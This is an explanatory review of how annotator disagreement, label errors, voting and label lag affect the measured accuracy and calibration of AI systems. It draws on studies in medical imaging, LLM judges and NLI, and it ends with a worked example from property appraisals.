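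Three general ophthalmologists graded the same images, and their majority found 83.8% of the moderate or worse cases. A specialist looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences between their majority grade and the consensus. Missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) accounted for 69, and confusion between disease and marks such as dust on the lens accounted for another 39.

The choice of label affected how much an AI system seemed to have improved. Krause and colleagues compared an earlier system with their new one by AUC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.986 against the majority vote and from 0.942 to 0.986 against the consensus, a gain almost a third larger. A plausible reason is that the new system received sharper images, in which a microaneurysm covered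 about seven pixels instead of one or less. Detecting microaneurysms does little to raise a system's AUC if the labels omit them. The researchers also used consensus grades to choose the new system's settings, which may have favoured it in the comparison against the consensus.

Discussion can change the standard as well as correct mistakes. The specialists found that the official definitions left some cases open, and they settled many of their disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions. They considered the result more exact than everyday clinical practice. They did not discuss images that all three had graded the same, so anything they all overlooked in those images is still missing from the consensus.

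Procedures that use less expert time can also miss errors that graders share. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a test of retinopathy software in Liberia, used two optometrists as graders and a senior ophthalmologist who ruled only on their disagreements. Suppose both graders are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the ophthalmologist is never wrong. If the graders err independently, they make the same mistake on 4% of items, and the label is right 96% of the time. With the easy and deceptive items described earlier, they make the same mistake on 13%, and the ophthalmologist never sees those images. Having the ophthalmologist check a random sample of the agreed cases would reveal such errors.

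### Scoring systems by expected credit

Both voting and discussion produce a single label, even for doubtful items. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) includes that doubt in the score. Its method runs a version of the Dawid–Skene loop on people's ratings of AI answers, then gives each answer its expected credit rather than the credit for its most probable rating. Suppose a wrong answer is worth 0 points, a partly right answer 0.5 and a right answer 1. If the loop gives an answer a 20% chance of being wrong, a 50% chance of being partly right and a 30% chance of being right, its expected credit is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.55. A system's score is its average credit over all its answers.

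Combining several judgments is meant to make rankings depend less on who did the rating. Bonagiri and colleagues tested this by repeatedly leaving out some raters and ranking the systems again. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers on which raters were unanimous only 16.6% of the time, the standard deviation of a system's rank averaged 0.26 under majority voting, 0.22 with the most probable Dawid–Skene labels and 0.20 with expected credit. With all 65 raters included, the three methods put the six chatbots in the same order, although one chatbot scored 0.48 under voting and 0.62 with expected credit.

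The advantage does not hold on other datasets. On two datasets where raters mostly agreed, every method gave a perfectly stable ranking, though each dataset had only two systems to rank. On 39 medical summaries with two raters, expected credit was less stable than voting, with a standard deviation of 0.59 against 0.50.

Stability is also different from accuracy, since a method that ignored the raters would be perfectly stable. In simulations where Bonagiri and colleagues knew the true answers, the most probable Dawid–Skene labels always gave more accurate scores than expected credit did. With only three labels per item, even a majority vote was more accurate than expected credit (a mean squared error of 0.0048 against 0.0057). Expected credit was clearly more accurate than voting when 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial (0.0055 against 0.0084). The method still assumes that raters'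 errors are independent, which Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A misconception shared by most raters would therefore affect the scores.

### When several answers are defensible

All these methods treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong. Plank uses the term "human label variation" for differences that remain when people give their best judgment. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the answers can't all be right. In one of her examples, a person asks a friend whether everything is OK, and the friend replies that they are just mad at their agent. An annotator could reasonably label the reply as yes or no. Plank cites a study of sentence meaning that found plausible variation of this kind in at least 20% of its data.

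Adding voters to an item that people disagree about makes the label more repeatable but no more correct. If 60% of people consider a comment abusive, a panel of five deciding by majority vote will label it abusive about 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. The larger panel reports the majority view more reliably, but the 40% who don't consider the comment abusive have not made a mistake.

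In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) object to some researchers' proposal to remove contested items from test sets. Scores might rise, but they would no longer measure performance on the task people care about. Basile and colleagues would rather keep each person's label and compare a system's probabilities with the share of people who chose each label, which also changes what it means for the system to be well calibrated.

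In medicine, a patient usually has one correct diagnosis, but the image may not contain enough information to identify it. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), every pathologist on the panel gave the same diagnosis for 424 of 792 cases, and at least five agreed on 720. A majority vote would therefore hide a dissenting opinion in 296 cases and produce no label in 72. In *Closing the AI generalization gap* (Rikhye et al., 2024), three dermatologists disagreed completely on 40.7% of skin cases from clinics, so a simple majority vote had no winner in those cases.

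Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues worked out how to score AI systems on cases like these in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023). They separate doubt caused by unreliable or scarce annotations, which better or more annotators could reduce, from doubt caused by the limits of the photograph, which would remain. Each case gets a probability for every possible condition instead of a single label, and they call these probabilities "plausibilities". A few opinions cannot determine the plausibilities exactly, so a statistical model draws many sets of them that are consistent with what the dermatologists wrote.

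If the same condition ranks first in every version, the label is certain. If it ranks first in only 70% of them, the "annotation certainty" is 0.7. A system that suggests three conditions gets credit equal to the share of versions in which one of the three ranks first. Averaging this credit over all cases gives an "uncertainty-adjusted" accuracy.

In one example, six dermatologists listed possible diagnoses for a photograph. Their two leading candidates were hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One AI system's three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma. Conventional scoring would mark this system right or wrong depending on which candidate narrowly ranked first. Under the main statistical model, it earned 0.7, while another system that suggested both conditions earned full credit.

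Stutz and colleagues applied the method to four systems that chose among 419 skin conditions. At least a quarter of the cases had considerable annotation uncertainty. For one system, the share of cases in which the top three suggestions included the most plausible condition varied by up to four percentage points, depending on which version of the plausibilities served as the truth. A gap of two or three points between systems could therefore come from the way the labels were combined. Scores against a single fixed label were typically higher than the adjusted scores. When a system's top two or three suggestions had to match the two or three most plausible conditions exactly, scores fell sharply and the order of the systems changed.

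The results depend on how much trust the evaluator places in the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate this, so they report results for a range of settings. Certainty and adjusted accuracy both fall as trust decreases. Their model also assumes the dermatologists' opinions are independent once the plausibilities are fixed, so it does not account for errors the dermatologists share.

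### Answers that people accept but do not choose

Vote shares lose information too, because each person can normally give only one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects language models that judge other systems' output. They call a rating task indeterminate if more than one rating can be correct. They contrast "forced choice", in which a rater must pick one option, with a "response set", in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

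Two invented comments illustrate the difference. For the first, 40% of raters think "toxic" is the only reasonable answer. The other 60% find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable and pick "toxic" one time in five when they have to choose, so the vote for "toxic" is 40% + 12% = 52%. For the second, 52% of raters accept only "toxic" and 48% accept only "not toxic", so the vote is again 52%. Yet every rater would accept "toxic" for the first comment, while 48% would reject it for the second.

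Guerdan and colleagues express this as a chain of three steps:

votes = F × E × θ

θ contains the shares of raters who, after careful thought, would accept each set of answers. E describes slips, such as overlooking an option or marking one by accident. F describes how raters pick a single answer from those they accept. An evaluator who sees only the votes can't work back to θ without knowing E and F.

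This affects the choice of a judge because people and language models may pick differently when two answers are reasonable. Suppose people who find a comment borderline usually choose "not toxic", and a language model usually chooses "toxic". Conventional validation counts these cases as errors by the model. Another model with poorer judgment could score higher because it, like people, usually chooses "not toxic" in borderline cases. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. At the largest gap, judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

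For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable would recover the missing information. With response sets, however, a rater in a hurry can mark every option, which looks the same as real indeterminacy.

### Telling carelessness from real differences

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Plank excludes attention slips from human label variation, and says that separating errors from real variation remains an open challenge. An evaluator who treats every minority label as a valid viewpoint will keep misclicks along with considered opinions.

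In repeat labelling, the evaluator gives people some of the same items again, once they have had time to forget their first answers. This can help separate slips from settled views because, as in the model by Chew and colleagues, only the slips vary from one sitting to the next.

On a yes-or-no task, the size of each effect follows from two agreement rates. Suppose each person has a settled answer to every item but gives the opposite one by mistake with probability s, independently each time. Two answers from the same person match if neither or both are slips:

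agreement with oneself = (1 − s)² + s²

If people repeat their own answers 82% of the time, s is 10%. Two people with the same settled answers would also match 82% of the time, and two people with opposite settled answers would match only 18% of the time. If different people actually agree on 65% of items, the share d on which their settled answers differ satisfies:

0.82(1 − d) + 0.18d = 0.65

This gives d = 0.27, so people in this example hold different views on about 27% of items. The rest of their disagreement comes from slips. If different people had agreed on 82% of items, slips would have explained all the disagreement, and a majority vote would have been a sensible remedy.

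The estimate makes people seem more careful than they are if they remember their first answers, and careless if they change their minds for good reasons. Slips are also more common on difficult items, so a single value of s is only an approximation, and it is better to estimate s separately for easy and hard material.

Repeating a judgment also can't show whether a consistent answer is right. An annotator who has misread the instructions will misread them again, and the language models that Zhang and Martinez tested repeated their judgments consistently but made many mistakes. Telling a consistent misunderstanding from a defensible reading requires something beyond the labels, such as the annotator's reasons, clearer instructions or an outcome that settles the question.

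## How do noisy or averaged labels change measured calibration?

Random errors in the labels make a system look more overconfident than it is, while majority voting can make it look underconfident. A reliability curve shows both effects. It plots how often the answer is yes against the probability the system stated. For a perfectly calibrated system, it is a diagonal line.

### Random errors flatten the curve

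Random label errors distort the points on this curve by the same formula as accuracy. Take all the items to which a system gives the same probability, and let m be the share whose true answer is yes. If labellers answer wrongly on a share e of items, whatever the item, then:

share labelled yes = e + (1 − 2e)m

With 10% of labels wrong, labellers mark 86% of items as yes in a group where 95% truly are, and 14% in a group where 5% truly are. Where half the true answers are yes, the errors cancel and the share marked yes stays at 50%. The calibration curve therefore becomes less steep, and a perfectly calibrated system appears overconfident at both high and low probabilities. The apparent gap at a stated probability p is e × |2p − 1|, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. Here, that is 9 points at 95% but only 2 points at 60%. Labelling more items gives a more precise estimate of this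 gap but does not shrink it.

Random label errors can also hide miscalibration. A system that assigns an 86% probability of yes to items that are truly yes 95% of the time is underconfident by 9 points, but it looks perfectly calibrated against these labels.

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, gives the formula for tasks with k possible answers. If A is the true accuracy in a confidence bin, and wrong labels are spread evenly over the incorrect answers, then:

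measured accuracy = (1 − e)A + e(1 − A)/(k − 1)

With k possible answers, label errors pull measured accuracy towards 1/k, rather than towards 50% as with two answers, so nearly every bin looks overconfident. With seven possible answers and 20% of labels wrong, a true accuracy of 95% is measured as 76%, and a true accuracy of 50% as 42%.

### Recalibrating on labels with random errors

Developers often recalibrate a finished system by adjusting its probabilities to fit a set of labelled examples. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the system's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. Raising T makes the system less confident, and a T of 1 leaves its probabilities unchanged. If some of the labels are wrong, the system looks overconfident and the best-fitting T is too high. On a yes-or-no question, a T of about 1.6 lowers a correctly calibrated 95%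 to 86%.

Penso measured how label errors affect recalibration by replacing 20% of the recalibration labels in three collections of medical images with random wrong ones. A network that sorted skin lesions into seven categories had an ECE of 1.7% before recalibration. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.6% with the original labels but raised it to 16.5% with the noisy ones. Protecting recalibration labels from errors is more important than protecting training labels, since in a separate experiment, training on labels with 20% noise lowered accuracy on the same task only from 90.9% to 89.8%.

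Penso inverts the formula to estimate the true accuracy in each bin, then chooses the T that best matches these estimates. This lowered the ECE on the skin lesions to 1.4%. The evaluator needs to know how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. A bad estimate of the error rate can make calibration worse than ignoring the errors would. On a set of chest X-rays where more than 60% of images had no finding and 5% of labels were wrong, the ECE was 4.3% with the true error rates, 12.9% with estimated ones, and 5.7% when the errors were ignored.

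### Majority votes harden the curve

Voting has the opposite effect when people hold different views and the evaluation is meant to measure how they divide. Suppose that 70% of people would call each of 100 comments abusive. A system that states 70% for every comment describes the public exactly. But a majority vote of a very large panel labels all 100 as abusive, so the evaluator sees 70% confidence and 100% accuracy and concludes that the system is badly underconfident.

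The size of this effect depends on the panel. If each label comes from one randomly chosen person, about 70% of the comments are labelled "abusive" and the system looks calibrated. With the majority vote of a panel of three the figure is 78%, and with a panel of five it is 84%. Larger panels therefore add distortion here, but they reduce it when the only problem is independent slips. If three labellers are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a true rate of 95% is measured as 92%, instead of the 86% measured with a single labeller.

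In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue against using majority labels to measure calibration on contested tasks. They require that a system count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts exactly how people divide on every item. Such a system always ranks the majority answer first, so its accuracy against the majority is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, so its ECE is 1 minus its average confidence. The system could bring its ECE to zero only by misstating how divided people are.

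One test of the argument used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On about 1,500 of these pairs, an "oracle" that predicted the distribution of the 100 votes had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had an ECE of 0.14 and so appeared better calibrated than the human votes themselves. The pairs had been selected because at most three of five earlier annotators agreed on them, so the oracle's ECE would be smaller on ordinary data.

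### Comparing a system with people item by item

Baan and colleagues propose three replacements for ECE, each comparing the system's probabilities with the vote shares on individual items:

- The entropy error is the entropy of the system's probabilities minus the entropy of the vote shares. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the answers, so a negative result means the system is less uncertain than people are.
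- The ranking score is the share of items on which the system puts all the answers in the same order as people do.
- The distribution error (DistCE) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the system's probabilities and the vote shares.

Suppose people divide 60%, 30% and 10% over three answers, and a system gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. The system ranks the answers correctly, but its entropy error is −0.29 and its distribution error is (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05)/2 = 0.20. If it gave 10%, 30% and 60% instead, its entropy error would be zero even though it favoured the least popular answer. Its distribution error would be 0.50, which is why Baan and colleagues consider this measure the most informative.

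Temperature scaling can reduce ECE much more than it reduces distribution error. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large errors, but fewer also had almost none. ECE can miss errors on individual items because it averages over many of them. If people split 90 to 10 on one item and 50 to 50 on another, a system that assigns 70% to both has the right average but is off by 20 points on each.

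To judge what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used the share that went to each label as a prediction. These predictions were much closer to the full vote than RoBERTa's, with or without temperature scaling. The 20 votes were part of the 100 used for scoring, which favours them, but too slightly to explain such a large difference.

The main drawback of the item-level measures is that they need many labels per item. If 70% of all annotators would choose one of two answers, the vote share in a panel of five is typically about 20 points away from 70%, so even a correct prediction of 70% would appear to have a sizeable error. The measures also count careless votes as real opinions.

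### Recalibrating towards a majority vote

Recalibrating a system on majority labels can make it overconfident about how far people agree. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, using artificial data in three clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of labels are one answer and 30% another, so the majority label is always the same. Temperature scaling on the majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the network more confident. Expected calibration error fell from 3.3% to 1.1% against the majority labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% against labels drawn at random in the true proportions.

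With real annotators, majority labels did less harm. For the network ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human labels each, temperature scaling on majority labels reduced ECE against randomly drawn human labels from 5.0% to 4.3%. Using all the human labels reduced it to 1.5%. For RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, ECE was 27.8% before recalibration, 10.6% with majority labels and 3.2% with all labels. Both models were so overconfident at first that recalibrating on majority labels still improved their calibration.

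*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that rates the severity of cyberbullying. Measured against the share of five annotators who chose each label, the model's Brier score improved from 0.294 to 0.182 after recalibration on majority labels, and to 0.144 after recalibration on the shares.

More flexible recalibration methods do not make up for using majority labels. Tao and colleagues tried one that can adjust every answer's probability separately, and with majority labels it did slightly worse than plain temperature scaling on both datasets. One randomly chosen label per item worked about as well as the full set of labels, with an ECE of 1.5% on CIFAR-10H and 2.8% on ChaosNLI. A single label doesn't show how much people disagree about an item, but over thousands of items the minority answers appear about as often as they do in the full set. Developers can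 therefore recalibrate with one label per item if the dataset's publisher has kept the individual labels, but not if only the majority votes survive.

### Whose uncertainty does a system learn?

The labels used in training also affect how well a system's uncertainty matches people's. Earlier studies had found benefits from training on "soft labels", which give each answer a probability instead of picking one. But collecting more human labels also corrects mistakes in the old ones, so the benefits could have come from either. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They asked 480 people to relabel images of digits. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

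The images came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from a set of deliberately ambiguous digits generated by a neural network. Relabelling changed the most popular answer for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the ambiguous ones. Pavlovic and colleagues then trained the same networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels.

Each network's score is its KL divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities predicts another and is zero for a perfect match. On MNIST images where annotators differed, the strongest network scored 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. Most of the improvement therefore came from the soft labels rather than from correcting mistakes. Where the annotators were unanimous, the three versions scored almost the same.

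The ambiguous digits came with model-generated soft labels, which did not reflect human doubt. The strongest network trained on them scored 1.61 on images where annotators differed, compared with 0.91 with human majority labels and 0.48 with human soft labels. Its average confidence on those images was 82%, compared with 61% for the same network trained on human soft labels. The comparison somewhat favours the human soft labels, since the networks were scored against labels of the same kind. It also covers only small networks, digits and one way of generating synthetic labels.

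### A vote share is not the probability of being right

If a question has one right answer, the vote share is usually a poor estimate of the probability that the majority is right. Suppose five labellers err independently, each is right 80% of the time, and the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A three-to-two majority has a vote share of 60% but is right 80% of the time. A four-to-one majority has a vote share of 80% and is right 98.5% of the time.

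Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found this underconfidence across 39 datasets of human labels, where vote shares had an average ECE of 12.0%. They also proved that, in a very large panel of independent labellers, vote shares can be calibrated only if the labellers are almost never wrong. The Dawid–Skene method was overconfident, with an average ECE of 13.6%, probably because it counts shared mistakes as independent evidence.

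A system recalibrated to match vote shares will tend to be underconfident about the true answer. To measure calibration against the true answer, the evaluator has to correct for the labellers' errors.

### Correcting each label

Hanada and Futami (2026) work out such a correction for yes-or-no tasks in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. They describe each labeller by two probabilities, together called the labeller's channel. The first, a, is the chance of answering yes when the truth is no, and the second, b, is the chance of answering yes when the truth is yes. The difference δ = b − a measures how informative the labeller's answers are, and at δ = 0 they carry no information.

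The correction assumes that a and b do not depend on the system's score once the true answer is fixed. Then, among items with the same score, labellers say yes to a share a + δm, where m is the share that are truly yes. This is the flattening formula again, with separate rates for the two kinds of error. To reverse it, the evaluator replaces each label A, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, with a corrected label:

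U = (A − a)/δ

Suppose a labeller says yes to 10% of items whose true label is no (a = 0.1) and 80% of items whose true label is yes (b = 0.8), so δ = b − a = 0.7. Subtracting a from each label and dividing by δ turns each yes (1) into 1.286 and each no (0) into −0.143. When the truth is yes, the average corrected label is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. When the truth is no, it is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. The corrected labels lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but their average equals the true label for both kinds of item.

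The noise-corrected ECE works like the ordinary ECE, but it compares each bin's average score with the bin's average corrected label. If a bin has an average score of 80% and this labeller says yes to 66% of its items, the uncorrected gap is 14 points. The average corrected label is (0.66 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.8, so the corrected gap is zero.

With several labellers, the evaluator corrects each one's labels separately, then takes an average that gives more weight to labellers whose corrected labels vary less. If the evaluator already knows the error rates, this works even when labellers make the same mistakes.

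### What two or three labellers can reveal

Evaluators rarely know a and b. They cannot estimate them from one labeller's answers, because a high share of yes labels could come from many true cases or many false alarms. With several labellers, they can estimate both values if the labellers' errors are independent of each other given the true answer and the system's score.

Hanada and Futami handle the case of two labellers by splitting the items into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group, an approach Hui and Walter developed for diagnostic tests. In each group, the evaluator records how often each labeller says yes and how often both do. This gives six measurements for six unknowns: two error rates for each labeller and the share of true yes answers in each group. The shares must differ between the groups, so the system's score must carry some information about the true answers, but it need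 not be calibrated.

With three labellers, the evaluator doesn't need to split the items. The labellers' answers to an item can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns provide seven independent measurements. There are also seven unknowns: six error rates, two for each labeller, and the overall share of items whose true answer is yes. Swapping the meanings of yes and no would fit the data equally well, so whether or not the items are split, the evaluator must also assume that a particular labeller says yes more often when the truth is yes.

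Hanada and Futami prove a limit on how far the corrected ECE is likely to be from the true ECE. It is the sum of three terms:

- One term comes from grouping different scores together, and narrower bins reduce it.
- Another comes from having a limited number of items. It grows with the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of items.
- The last comes from errors in the estimates of a and b. Labelling more evaluation items with the same estimates does not reduce it.

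Both the sampling term and the error-rate term are divided by δ, so the limit on the error is larger for weaker labellers. With ten bins, 10,000 items and 95% probability, the sampling term is 5.8 points for a single labeller with δ = 0.8 and 23 points for one with δ = 0.2. Typical errors are much smaller than the limit. In simulations with 8,000 items and three fairly accurate labellers, the corrected ECE was off by 0.4 to 1.3 points on average. Majority voting did almost as well in some of these simulations, because two of the three labellers were rarely wrong on the same item. The limit can't serve as a confidence interval, because it depends on the true error rates.

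### Testing the correction

Hanada and Futami first tested recalibration on four datasets about income, credit default, mortgages and medical spending. They treated the original labels as the truth and simulated two to four labellers with error rates between 2% and 30%. They then recalibrated six types of model, using either the average of the noisy labels or the corrected labels. One method, fixed-bin recalibration, replaces every score in a bin with the average label in that bin. The table gives the ECE on separate test items, in percent, measured against the original labels:

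| Dataset | No recalibration | Fixed bins, noisy labels | Fixed bins, corrected labels | Temperature, noisy labels | Temperature, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 9.17 | 0.80 | 12.22 | 3.00 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 9.06 | 1.51 | 12.50 | 5.54 |
| HMDA | 6.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 | 15.33 | 4.44 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 10.56 | 2.39 | 19.12 | 12.09 |

Recalibrating on noisy labels made calibration worse in seven of these eight comparisons and left it almost unchanged in the other. Recalibrating on corrected labels improved it in every case except temperature scaling on MEPS, the medical spending data, where the ECE rose from 10.65% to 12.09%. The corrected labels probably didn't cause this increase, since fixed bins reduced the ECE to 2.39% on the same data. Temperature scaling can only move probabilities towards or away from 50%, so it cannot fix a system whose probabilities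 are all too high or all too low. Platt scaling, which can also shift them up or down, reached 3.37% with corrected labels.

These simulated labellers obeyed the method's assumptions. For a harder test, Hanada and Futami used CIFAR-10N, in which three people labelled each of 50,000 photographs. They reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles and recalibrated CLIP, a general image model, with fixed bins. The photographs' original labels served as reference labels. Again, the figures are ECE in percent:

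| Recalibration of CLIP | Against reference labels | Against vote shares | Noise-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.129 | 2.825 | 2.436 |
| Fitted to vote shares | 4.351 | 0.450 | 4.695 |
| Fitted to corrected labels | 0.470 | 4.291 | 0.482 |

An evaluator with only the vote shares would conclude that fitting to them had removed most of the calibration error and that the correction had made calibration worse, the reverse of what the reference labels show. The noise-corrected ECE led to the right conclusion in both cases without using the reference labels. These results come from only one dataset, and the five fits behind each average shared the same test photographs.

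Tao and colleagues also used photographs from CIFAR-10, but they recommend fitting probabilities to the annotators' vote shares. The advice differs because a probability fitted to vote shares predicts whether another person would call the photograph an animal, while one corrected for label errors predicts whether it shows an animal. For photographs of animals and vehicles, most users would want to know what they actually show. But there is no such fact about whether a comment is abusive, so correcting for label errors would treat minority opinions as mistakes.

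### When label errors depend on the score

The assumption that error rates do not depend on the system's score can easily fail, because items that are hard for a system are often hard for people too. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system states 95%, 60%, 40% and 5% for equal numbers of items. Labellers are wrong on 2% of the items at 95% and 5%, and on 30% of those at 60% and 40%. The true ECE is zero, but the measured ECE is 3.9% without correction and 11.3% after correcting all labels with the average error rate of 16%. The corrected share of yes answers among the 95% items is 114%, and an impossible figure like this is a sign that the assumption has failed.

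In *LWCAL*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recalibrate a system without estimating label error rates. Their method gives less weight to labels to which the system assigns low probability, on the assumption that many of them are wrong. They tested it on nine small datasets with simulated errors in 10% to 40% of the training and recalibration labels. For one type of model, it reduced average ECE from 18.8% to 11.3%. The same kind of recalibration gave 14.7% with equal weights and 5.7% with error-free recalibration labels.

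This approach has a weakness because it relies on the same system it is recalibrating. If the system is confidently wrong, the labels that would reveal the mistake look like labelling errors and lose most of their influence. The benefit also depends on how many labels are wrong. With 10% wrong, the method cut ECE from 15.8% to 5.3%, but with 40% wrong it raised ECE from 18.5% to 19.8%.

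## What happens when the labels lag behind reality?

When labels lag, an evaluator marks a system down for reflecting a change before the labels do. A system that repeats old labels can score higher, and its advantage depends on how quickly the labels catch up.

### The partial-adjustment model

The appraiser who valued an office block at $10 million, saw evidence for $12 million and settled on $11 million was averaging the new evidence with the old valuation. The partial-adjustment model expresses this habit as a formula:

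new label = α × true value + (1 − α) × previous label

Here α is the speed of adjustment, between 0 and 1. The appraiser's α was 0.5. At α = 1 there is no lag, and at α = 0 the label never changes.

Suppose a building's true value and its label both start at 100, the true value jumps to 120 and stays there, and α = 0.4. The first new label is 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 100 = 108. The table compares a perfect system, which answers 120 every time, with a system that repeats the previous label.

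| Period after the jump | Label | Measured error, perfect system | Measured error, copying system | True error, copying system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 112.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 12 |
| 3 | 115.7 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 7.2 |

The copying system has the lower measured error in every period, although the perfect system makes no errors at all.

The same pattern holds for a jump of any size. The gap is the distance between the true value and the previous label. The new label covers a fraction α of that gap, so the perfect system's measured error is (1 − α) × gap and the copying system's is α × gap. When α is below 0.5, the copying system has the lower measured error, with a lead of (1 − 2α) × gap. In the example, the lead is 4 points just after the jump and 1.4 points two periods later. The lead shrinks toward zero if the true value stops moving, so copying has the largest advantage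 when the true value is changing fastest. A system that moved exactly 40% of the way from the old label to the true value would have a measured error of zero, because the labellers adjust by the same fraction.

Applying the formula repeatedly shows that each label is a weighted average of the current and past true values. With α = 0.4, the current value has a weight of 40%, the one before it 24%, and the one before that 14.4%. The average age of the information in a label is (1 − α)/α periods, which is 1.5 here.

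### When the errors cancel

Over a long test, one might expect the errors from rises and falls to cancel. For a perfect system, the signed errors (its answer minus the label) add up to:

total signed error = (1 − α)/α × (last label − starting label)

In the example, the total is 1.5 × 15.7 ≈ 23.5, the sum of 12, 7.2 and 4.3. The total is zero only if the labels finish where they started and α stays constant. If the true value keeps rising by 2 per period, the perfect system eventually appears to overvalue the building by 3 in every period, however long the test lasts.

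If labellers react more slowly to bad news, the signed errors don't cancel even when the value returns to its starting point. Suppose α is 0.4 while the value rises from 100 to 120, but 0.2 while it falls back. Once the labels have caught up each time, the signed errors total +30 for the rise and −80 for the fall, so the perfect system appears to undervalue the building on average. Most evaluations use absolute or squared errors, which never cancel because rises and falls both add to them.

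### Why property appraisals lag

Appraisals lag partly because appraisers anchor on earlier valuations, though this effect may be weaker in practice than in experiments. Alcock, Lizieri and colleagues (2012), in *Private Commercial Real Estate Returns and the Valuation Process*, cite work by Diaz from 1997 suggesting that anchoring shrinks or disappears when experts value property in areas they know. Appraisals also lag because appraisers rely on sales of similar buildings, which took place some time before the valuation.

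An index can also lag because of temporal aggregation, the combining of valuations from different dates into one figure, even if every appraisal was accurate when it was made. Suppose appraisers value every building in an index once a year, a quarter of them in each quarter. If all prices jump by 20% on October 1, only the buildings valued after that date reflect the jump at the end of the year, so the index rises by just 5%.

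Blending old and new evidence can also be the most accurate method available. Alcock and colleagues point out that the economists Quan and Quigley made this argument in their original model of smoothing. A single sale price is a noisy guide to value because buyers and sellers make mistakes and have different information. Suppose the old valuation is typically off by 5% and an estimate from one new sale is typically off by 10%. If the errors are independent, the best blend gives the new sale a weight of 20% and is typically off by 4.5%. With five such sales, the best weight on the new evidence rises to 56%. An appraiser who follows this rule gives the best estimate for each building, but the valuations still lag. In an index, the random errors average out but the lag remains.

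The speed of adjustment should therefore fall when few buildings are sold. In the UK, purchases recorded in a large property database were 80% lower in 2008 than in 2006. Alcock and colleagues modelled quarterly UK returns, allowing smoothing to vary with economic conditions, and found more smoothing in falling markets, particularly when share prices were also falling sharply. But the difference may be modest. *Robust Desmoothed Real Estate Returns* (Delfim and Hoesli, 2020) reports that Clayton and colleagues also found the most smoothing when sales were scarce, but that their estimates stayed close to the single value researchers normally assume.

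### Comparing appraisals with sale prices

In a UK index based on monthly valuations, the correlation between one month's return and the next was 0.90 from 1986 to 2011. If true values moved unpredictably from month to month, this would imply an α of about 0.1. But some of the correlation comes from the steady rental income included in returns, and some may come from momentum in property prices themselves.

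Sale prices give a more direct comparison. Delfim and Hoesli compared two US indices of quarterly returns from 1984 to 2018. The standard deviation was 2.07% for the index based on appraisals and 4.32% for the one based on sales. In the partial-adjustment model, if changes in the true value are independent, the ratio of the two standard deviations is:

variation in labels / variation in true values = √(α/(2 − α))

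The observed ratio of 0.48 corresponds to an α of about 0.37. This estimate is probably too low, because noise in sale prices adds to the variation in the sales index. For part of the period, the sales index also used appraisals, through ratios of sale price to appraised value. Comparing the indices also can't show how far individual appraisals were from the prices buyers later paid.

Appraisal and sales indexes differ enough to change investment decisions. Delfim and Hoesli calculated the mix of property, shares and bonds with the best return for its risk. Property made up 73% of the mix with the appraisal index and 38% with the sales index, because appraisals made property look safer than it was.

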